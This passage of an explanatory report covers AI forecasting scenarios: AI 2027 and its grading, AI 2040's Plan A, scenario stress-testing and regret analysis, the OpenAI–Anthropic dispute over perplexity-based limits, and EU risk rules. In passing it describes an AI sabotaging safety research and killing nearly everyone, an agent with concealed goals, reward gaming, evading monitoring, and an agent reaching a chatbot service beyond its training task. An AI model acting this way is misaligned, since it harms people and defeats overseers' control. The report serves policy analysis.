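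Researchers at OpenBrain then find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research. The story splits when a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

- **Race:** OpenBrain continues. Its AI designs successors that share its own goals, governments and companies hand over more and more decisions, and robots build factories that build more robots. The American and Chinese systems, both misaligned, agree on a false peace. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.
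- **Slowdown:** OpenBrain spends a few months moving to a safer way of building AI, and it works. China's AI is still misaligned, but the American one is not, and the two countries reach a deal.

The authors considered the race ending more likely. They wrote the other ending partly to show what success might require and partly to avoid looking too certain of disaster. They also tried to write a version in which solving alignment took much longer than two or three months, but Lifland says they could not find geopolitical assumptions that made it realistic. Their failure showed that the hardest part of a hopeful story to explain was how developers would get that extra time.

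### How AI 2027 has fared so far

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by the middle of the year (up from 72%) | 74.5% |
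| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| The leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October (OpenAI) |
| Other companies are 3–9 months behind the leader | The top American companies are 0–2 months apart |
| The 80% time horizon for coding grows as in the timeline model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction and got results between 0.58 and 0.66. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a higher mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, because seven of them concern compute, which mostly grew on schedule. The authors had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of that year was close to the figure they had started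 from.

Dividing the time between publication and an event by the pace gives the event's new timing. For example, an event dated January 2027 comes 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, it would take 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months and arrive in December 2027. The same calculation puts superintelligence in mid-2029. The authors moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and research staff.

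Rescheduling assumes that events are following the same path more slowly. This looks reasonable for coding, since the story's section on early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation" and coding agents did spread quickly that year. It does not work for Chinese policy. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI research in mid-2026 and directs most new chips to a single site. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that this had apparently not happened by August.

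The August update raised the overall pace to between 0.7 and 0.9. Some of that rise may come from the update no longer grading the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been much slower than in the story. One prediction already looks badly wrong. On a path that matches the story, the original timeline model gives an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) for the end of 2026. In November, METR reported a 50% time horizon of 27 hours for public models, and the 80% horizon is always shorter.

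The authors' forecasts have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August he moved his forecast slightly earlier again. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

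By then the team preferred a new method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the level for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The result depends heavily on current uplift, which is hard to measure. The date would be September 2027 if current uplift were 4, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and spring 2030 if it were 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound.

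Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker support for that date than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three, and the authors admit that they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views.

### The dispute over the timeline model

The most detailed criticism came from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). It concerns only the forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive. The simpler of the forecast's two models extends the 80% time horizon until it reaches the level such a coder would need. Lifland set that level at 10 years of human work, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.

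The model gave a weight of about 45% to the same curve as in the OECD's accelerating scenario, where each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting length. A curve that starts at 15 minutes reaches 10 years (at 2,000 working hours a year) in about 37 months, and one that starts at 15 nanoseconds takes about 45. Starting with a time horizon 60 billion times shorter would therefore delay the superhuman coder by only eight months.

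The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This answers the nanosecond example, where the first doubling would then take about 16 years, but it does not show that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the reduction were 5%, the curve would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45.

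AI 2027 gives two arguments for some acceleration in the growth of time horizons. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point if such an AI is ever to exist. It also argues that long tasks share skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years takes less new ability than going from one minute to two. Neither argument indicates when the acceleration starts, and METR's results do little to settle the question. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to those results almost equally well, but one became infinite by 2030 while the other had reached a time horizon of only a few months by then.

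Some of the other faults were plain mistakes. When titotal ran the model backwards, AI in 2022 appeared to make research slower than having no AI. This was due to a bug in how the code increased the research multiplier from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 for a superhuman coder. The code took the geometric mean of the multipliers themselves, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to apply this to the amount above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The authors had also presented the forecast with a graph that did not come from the model. Time horizons in 2025 grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted in that graph.

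Fixing the bug moved the median date by about nine months. Combined with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own, the fix moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid titotal $500, but maintained that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone.

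The objection to the curve still stands. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project itself wrote that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder needs, and that disagreement over the shape of the curve can lead to vastly different predictions. The corrections do not rule out very fast progress, and 30% is still a high probability for something so consequential. The critique also has little bearing on the rest of the story, since the year did not come from the model. The 2027 date is best read as the considered guess of a few well-informed people, accompanied by a model that shows how it could be right.

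titotal also advised people to choose plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty about AI. The authors agreed, but added that such plans have to work if AI arrives soon as well as if it arrives late.

### A recommended future: AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* addresses how to get years instead of months to make AI safe, a problem the team in the slowdown ending failed to solve. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. In its *AI 2040* announcement, the AI Futures Project describes Plan A as what the authors think should happen, rather than what will happen.

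Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises the story. In the late 2020s, an American president concludes that the United States cannot slow down safely unless China does too, and proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. In the early 2030s, they gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI that matches the best human experts, keep it inside secure data centres, and use it to work on alignment. Around 2040, once they are confident in the results, they let development continue to superintelligence.

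In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo reduced the plan to four principles: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the changes reversible in case the agreement fails.

### Working backwards from 2040

In backcasting, planners start from a goal and ask what would have to be true shortly before it is reached, then what would have to be true before that, until they arrive at something people can do now. AI 2040 tells its story in chronological order, but its logic is easier to see by working backwards from its ending.

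| Date | What the plan needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | A reliable way to align superintelligence | This is the goal |
| Mid-2030s to 2040 | Expert-level AI working on alignment, with nobody building anything stronger | Kokotajlo doubts that people alone could solve the problem in a decade |
| From about 2030 | Nearly all AI chips in data centres that both countries can inspect | Neither country would pause if the other could race in secret |
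| 2028–2029 | An agreement, and monitoring equipment in development | The equipment needs one to two years of work |
| Now | Prototypes, and engineers who know how to build them | A president cannot offer inspections that nobody can carry out |

This exercise mainly produces deadlines. If the monitoring equipment needed five years instead of two, a pause in 2030 would require work to have begun in 2025, and the plan's dates would no longer be consistent. The team also estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to become dangerous, so the plan allows for a ten-year pause but not a fifty-year one. According to Lawfare, the team calls this way of testing a policy "scenario scrutiny". It can expose problems in a sensible-sounding proposal, such as "international coordination on AI", by requiring someone to specify who inspects what, and in which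 year.

A story of this kind cannot show that anyone will take the steps it recommends. Alexander explains that the United States is assumed to act wisely, while other countries have to behave believably. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply about a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo still recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

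### Objections to Plan A

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change on which the policy depends. The assumption is partly fair for a president deciding whether to propose the deal, because the president controls that decision. But the plan also needs Congress, the AI companies and at least two later presidents to cooperate until 2040, and no president controls them. Friedman notes that the plan's own estimate of the chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years is about 48%. Alexander answers that governments in a crisis turn to whatever plan is ready. This is a good reason to write the plan, but it doesn't make the later cooperation more likely.

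The high chance of collapse makes another objection more serious. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, points out that the deal pauses software progress but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then fails, the race resumes with up to 10,000 times as much compute, and AI could improve far faster than if nobody had paused. The principle of reversibility is meant to prevent this. If the deal breaks down, Kokotajlo wants countries to destroy the data centres built since it was made. They would have to do so just when they trust each other least and have most use for the chips, which makes this one of the weakest steps in the plan.

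Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement that avoids part of this danger. It would restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research until development can proceed safely, while keeping today's safe applications available. Kokotajlo's team replies that agreements do not last forever, so the countries should use the time to solve alignment with the help of stronger AI. The choice between these plans depends on whether expert-level AI can do that research before the agreement fails, and neither side can yet show whether it can.

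Other critics doubt the plan's economics. The plan has the economy growing around 85% a year by 2032–33, whereas the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave a median of 3.5% for the late 2040s even if AI progress was rapid. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the growth figures too optimistic but thinks the plan could work without such fast growth. That seems right for the inspections and the pause, but it is less clear for the payments that support the population once only 8% of Americans have jobs, because those payments depend on the growth.

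A recommended future can also fail because people don't want it. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn separates reasons the plan would miss its authors' goals from reasons it would destroy things 1a3orn values. More detailed modelling could answer objections about whether the plan works but can't settle a disagreement about what is worth protecting.

Séb Krier, another critic, argues that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls this the opposite of the truth. The plan allows some flexibility, since the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But the published story follows one course of events. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the American government in the story never takes over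 the AI companies, even though voters are alarmed by their power. An official considering the plan would need to know whether the agreement with China could survive such a takeover.

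## Testing a plan against several scenarios

An official considering a plan like the one in *AI 2040* needs to know how it would do in futures other than the one in the story. A *stress test* is a check of whether a plan still meets its aims under a demanding scenario. A *robust plan* performs acceptably across many scenarios, though it may be best in none. "Acceptably" needs a number, such as a maximum cost, or the testers can call almost any result acceptable. *Regret* is how much worse a plan does in a scenario than the best available plan for that scenario. If C(p, s) is the cost of plan p in scenario s, then

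regret(p, s) = C(p, s) − the lowest cost of any plan in s.

### An illustrative choice between three plans

Suppose a government is deciding how much to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, banks and the power grid. With light preparation, it publishes guidance and relies on existing agencies. With full preparation, it immediately hires a large response force and imposes strict security rules. With staged preparation, it hires a small team, drafts the rules, and expands its preparations when an agreed trigger occurs. The costs below are invented and include both the preparation and the damage, with regrets in brackets.

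| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 (0) | 8 (2) | 40 (25) | 25 |
| Full | 10 (9) | 10 (4) | 15 (0) | 9 |
| Staged | 4 (3) | 6 (0) | 22 (7) | 7 |

Staged preparation has the smallest maximum regret, so a government that follows the *minimax regret* rule would choose it. But its cost of 22 in take-off assumes that the trigger fires in time. If the trigger fires late and that cost rises to 30, the largest regret for staged preparation becomes 15, and full preparation is the better choice.

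A government willing to assign probabilities to the scenarios can compare expected costs instead. With probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%, staged preparation with a late trigger has an expected cost of 0.5 × 4 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.15 × 30 = 8.6, compared with 9.3 for light preparation and 10.75 for full preparation. A third rule is to choose the plan whose worst-case cost is lowest.

| Decision rule | Best plan if the trigger fires on time | Best plan if it fires late |
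|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum regret | Staged (7) | Full (9) |
| Lowest expected cost | Staged (7.4) | Staged (8.6) |
| Lowest worst-case cost | Full (15) | Full (15) |

The worst-case rule, which economists call max-min when they measure benefits instead of costs, ignores how a plan performs outside its worst scenario. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, describes the rule as often too conservative.

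Minimax regret ignores likelihood, so even a 1% chance of a late trigger would switch the choice to full preparation. Adding a plan that the government would reject can also change the choice. Suppose a fourth plan, shutting down most AI services at once, costs 30 in the first two worlds and 5 in take-off. Its largest regret is 29, so the government would reject it. But it lowers the best possible cost in take-off from 15 to 5. This raises the largest regret to 17 for staged preparation but only to 10 for full preparation, so full preparation now wins even if the trigger works.

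If the relative odds of slow and continued progress stay fixed, staged preparation with a timely trigger has the lowest expected cost when the probability of take-off is between 5% and 43%. With a late trigger, the range narrows to 9% to 26%. The economists' 14% for rapid progress falls within both ranges, while the appliedAI Institute's 45% is above both, although the two groups define fast progress differently.

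A government should therefore choose its rule before it sees the table, because afterwards each faction can pick the rule that favours its plan. Expected cost is a suitable rule when the country can absorb the losses and its advisers can defend the probabilities. The other two rules make more sense when one bad outcome would be ruinous. In this example, though, the government would learn more by examining the trigger than by arguing about rules. Staged preparation has the smallest maximum regret as long as it costs less than 24 in take-off, so a more reliable trigger could be worth a lot of money.

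The costs are also open to dispute. Sarma and colleagues note that the harm from being unprepared is vivid, while the costs of premature regulation are diffuse because nobody can count the innovations that were never pursued. If such hidden costs raised the total cost of full preparation in the slow world from 10 to more than 16, staged preparation would have the smaller maximum regret even with a late trigger.

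### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making*, in which analysts run a plan through hundreds or thousands of computed futures instead of three. The analysts first write down the plan, its aims, the drivers that could affect it and a model that connects them. They run the model with many combinations of driver values, without having to estimate how likely each one is. Then they look for what the failures have in common. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines this step, *scenario discovery*, as finding the combinations of inputs for which a proposed policy does worse than the alternatives. Finally, they revise the plan and test it again.

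In robust decision making, a scenario describes where a particular plan fails, so testing the plan produces the scenarios. The work behind the British AI scenarios went in the opposite order: experts selected the scenarios first, and officials then tested policies against them.

Staged preparation is one example, again with invented numbers. Suppose the trigger fires when AI's time horizon reaches 160 hours, and the serious danger begins three doublings later, at 1,280 hours. If each doubling takes T months, the government has 3T months to act, and the plan fails if putting the full measures in place takes longer. Let the doubling time vary evenly between 2 and 8 months and the government's delay between 6 and 24 months. The plan then fails in half of all futures. Analysts can describe these failures broadly or narrowly.

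| Description of the failures | Share of all failures covered | Share of the futures described in which the plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time under 5 months and delay over 15 months | 50% | 100% |
| Doubling time under 6 months and delay over 12 months | 78% | 88% |

The narrower description includes no false alarms but leaves out half the failures. The broader one is probably more useful to a minister because it shows that a delay of more than a year is dangerous unless AI progress is fairly slow.

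The analysts then try revising the plan. Setting the trigger one doubling earlier, at 80 hours, reduces the failures from 50% of futures to 30%. Passing the emergency legislation in advance, so that the delay is never more than 12 months, reduces them to 17%. These percentages are shares of the futures the analysts chose to compute and shouldn't be read as probabilities. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the government would have less than 11 months, so a 12-month delay would still be too long.

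*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for AI companies' safety policies. It argues that planning around a single forecast leads either to gridlock, when people can't agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence, when the future turns out differently. The paper doesn't run any policy through a model.

Such a model would be hard to build. The example above needed only a doubling time and a delay, but a real model would have to connect AI capabilities to harm. Sarma and colleagues say researchers lack validated models of how technical capability leads to changes in society. A team could still use several rival models and look for plans that work acceptably in all of them.

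### What makes a trigger usable

Sarma and colleagues use triggers such as AI completing several-week software projects, and argue that different policies need different kinds of trigger. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it is sold. Help for workers can wait until effects such as job losses are observed, but governments need years to set up the benefit and retraining schemes, so they have to start this work before the losses appear. Support for research should continue regardless of timelines.

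An indicator has to give enough warning. METR's latest figures are a time horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon would reach 120 hours, or three working weeks, about eight months after November 2026. An official who checked once a year would find that it had grown tenfold since the last check. Sarma and colleagues therefore want monitoring that is closer to real time.

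An indicator also has to keep working as AI improves. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath among the tests on which AI remained well below expert level. By September, Epoch AI had declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated. Outsiders also need to be able to check the indicator, but those that give early warning are often hard for them to check. The share of AI research done by AI could give very early warning, but the companies hold the data. Anyone can look up the unemployment rate, but it rises only after the disruption has begun.

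Mengesha notes that false alarms from a badly set trigger damage its credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. In the illustrative example, a false alarm in the slow world might raise the cost of staged preparation from 4 to about 10, the same as full preparation there.

There is more disagreement about whether a trigger should lead to action automatically. Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, and they think the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They would instead use indicators to structure continuing assessment.

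Mengesha wants firmer commitments and proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each, at what threshold and with what resources. Companies could post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when a threshold in their own plan was reached. He cites experiments in which players must jointly pay to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when they don't know where the threshold lies, even among players who would prefer to cooperate.

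The lack of response to past milestones is weak evidence against Mengesha's proposal, because no government had promised to do anything when AI passed a bar exam. But Sarma and colleagues are right that a threshold chosen years ahead may measure the wrong thing. A reasonable compromise would be for the trigger to automatically start measures that are easy to carry out and reverse, along with a review that must decide on more demanding measures by a fixed date.

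### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an indicator on which AI companies could base shared limits. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he recommends *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also known as pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it).

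Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, which consists of the company's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%. A later model that scored 0.76 (about 47%) began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 (about 50%) but doesn't know what they will be.

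Pachocki mainly argues that perplexity stays informative while ordinary benchmarks saturate, and that it works however much of AI development AI does. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, adding that the test for passing the first threshold should concern how well people can monitor the models. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

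Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he objected that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to write code or solve problems. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index.

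| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, although their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. If they can't improve pretraining, they may rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can directly teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers would use the wait to find better training methods. Progress could be unusually fast once the limit was lifted, and Davidson fears the same would happen if Plan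 A's agreement collapsed.

Pachocki had already conceded part of this. He acknowledges in his post that perplexity misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, is hard to compare between companies, and doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go. He also proposed using it with "other measurements". Kaplan would put more weight on these, and suggests capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based inside the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

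Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence against using perplexity alone, but a falling loss can still be a useful warning. A rule could apply when *either* loss or capability passes its limit. Limits of 0.89 for loss and 145 for capability, for example, would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. Perplexity also has an advantage over the compute thresholds that some rules use. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than a quarter of CFG's figure for Grok 3. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed those models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers perplexity useful, although he thinks it misses at least half the picture.

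Developers may not have long to agree. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the recent one. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that part of the acceleration could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small. Outsiders can't settle the question because, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, the test uses OpenAI's internal code.

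### Advice to governments

The Government Office for Science wants British departments to use its five scenarios as a common baseline and to write more detailed versions for their own fields. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six actions the office recommends. Teams should ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, and what they would need to monitor to know which future was approaching. They should test their plan against every scenario, find where it fails, and look for changes that would help in several of them. They should also consider which scenario would be best, how people elsewhere would view it, and whether their own proposal makes some scenarios more likely.

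Suppose a regulator allows motor insurers to settle claims with AI agents and relies on customers' complaints to catch mistakes. In Slow Burn, agents settle few claims without review, so complaints may be enough. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply the leading systems, and one faulty update could affect most insurers in the same week and overwhelm the complaints service. In Take-Off, an agent with concealed goals might overpay certain claimants, who would have no reason to complain. Auditing a random sample of settled claims would help in all three scenarios. The audits would cost little in Slow Burn, and the regulator could start them now.

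The six actions don't include setting a pass mark or choosing a decision rule. This makes the method easy for a policy team to use in a workshop, but two teams could test the same plan and reach opposite verdicts. The regulator could avoid this by defining failure in advance, for example as more than 2% of settlements being wrong and nobody discovering the errors within three months.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has given similar advice. News Ghana reports that Bo Li, its deputy managing director, told the fund's spring meetings on 15 April 2026 that governments should not lock policy into "one view about the speed of diffusion". He described two scenarios developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others. Adoption is gradual and uneven in one, and faster and more widespread in the other, where countries may have to make large economic adjustments early. Li recommended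 policies with high *option value*, which is the value of keeping later choices open. In the earlier example, staged preparation costs 3 more than light preparation if progress is slow, but in take-off it saves 18, or 10 if the trigger is late.

Others have looked for measures worth taking in any scenario. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* describes a workshop that the nonprofit planned for July 2026 with the Windfall Trust. Representatives of unions, industry and civil society were to test draft recommendations against a slow and a fast scenario, drawn partly from the OECD's work, and identify "no-regrets" actions. Taken literally, "no regrets" means that a plan is the best available in every scenario, and none of the three plans in the example meets that standard. Low regret is a more realistic aim, and the measures that Sarma and colleagues recommend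 under any timeline probably achieve it. They include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination.

### Stress tests in finance

Financial supervisors already use stress tests with a pass mark. They specify a severe recession, each bank calculates its losses, and the supervisors compare the bank's remaining capital with a minimum. If a bank has capital equal to 14% of its risk-weighted assets and the minimum is 7%, it passes if losses lower that ratio by 5 percentage points and fails if they lower it by 8. A bank that fails may have to raise capital or cut its dividend.

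In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. In one scenario, trading agents at several banks, all built on the same model, might sell the same assets at once. In another, the model's supplier might go offline for three days. Supervisors could measure the damage from the first in lost capital, but the second would need a different measure, such as how many payments a bank could still process. They would also have to estimate how similarly the agents would behave, with far less history to draw on than they have for recessions.

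### Evidence of changed decisions

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. This is evidence that officials find them useful, but not that any policy changed as a result. A team might leave a plan unchanged because the test showed that it works, or despite finding a serious weakness.

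AI companies have paused or delayed training for safety reasons, but the known examples don't show that scenario tests led to these decisions. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. InfoCom cites a TechCrunch report linking the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any incident.

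To show that a test changed a decision, a department would need a record of the original plan, the failure the test revealed, and the revised plan. It would also help to record what officials already intended to change, since they may use a scenario to justify a decision they have already made. Mengesha's registry would provide some of this evidence. Its filings would be dated, so outsiders could compare a company's plans before and after an exercise if the authority gave them access.

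## Scenarios in safety rules, company plans and crisis exercises

The British, OECD and CFG scenarios are *world scenarios*, which describe general conditions in 2030, including how capable AI is, who controls it and how widely people use it. AI developers and emergency planners often use "scenario" more narrowly, to mean the steps by which one particular harm could come about. Such a *risk scenario* might describe a criminal group using an AI model to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom.

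### How the world changes the risk

How likely a harm is can depend on the scenario. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four dangers in each of four scenarios. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. In Light-Touch, companies carry on with little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage rival projects.

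| World | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high only in the Light-Touch scenario, where they expect companies to release very capable models openly. They think switching to a national project would keep such models away from terrorists but make war more likely. The ratings are their own judgements, and they rate a halt best. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt.

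Others match each world with a single main danger. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office invited about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives to discuss five worlds. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota link stalled AI with misuse, a single controllable superintelligence with global tyranny, and two or more such systems with war. These pairings are easy to remember, but a reader could conclude that misuse stops mattering once AI advances, even though Cass-Beggs and da Mota also recommend limits on advanced systems that could help attackers. A grid with an entry for every danger in every world avoids this problem.

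### One misuse risk in two worlds

The hospital attack illustrates this in more detail. Slow Burn and Open Frontier, two of the British scenarios, have the same capability score, so any difference between them comes from other drivers. In Open Frontier, anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders, while in Slow Burn defenders mostly keep up. The figures below are invented and leave out attacks that don't use AI.

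| Step | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try in a year | 200 | 600 |
| Share that get useful help from a model | 30% | 90% |
| Share of those that find a weakness before the hospital repairs it | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those that stop the hospital from working | 25% | 25% |
| Successful attacks in a year | 3 | 54 |

The Open Frontier scenario has 18 times as many successful attacks, although its AI is no more capable. Three times as many groups attempt an attack, three times the share get help, and twice the share find a weakness in time.

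The two worlds also need different defences. Suppose AI companies detect and close the accounts of half the groups that misuse their models. If nearly all the groups in Slow Burn depend on such accounts, successful attacks there fall from 3 to 1.5. In Open Frontier, the groups can switch to a downloaded model, so the number stays close to 54. Better backup systems that halve the last percentage would halve successful attacks in both worlds, which makes them the more robust measure.

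Open models help defenders too. If hospitals used them to find and fix weaknesses sooner, and the 40% fell to 20%, Open Frontier would have 27 successful attacks instead of 54. A risk scenario that left out the state of the world would not show any of these differences. A developer that tested its model only against today's conditions could badly misjudge the risk in 2030.

### What the EU asks of developers

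Developers of the most advanced models now write risk scenarios partly because of European law. The EU's AI Act obliges them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms linked to the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

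The Act itself is binding, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover and to have a model restricted or recalled. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Some of them concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

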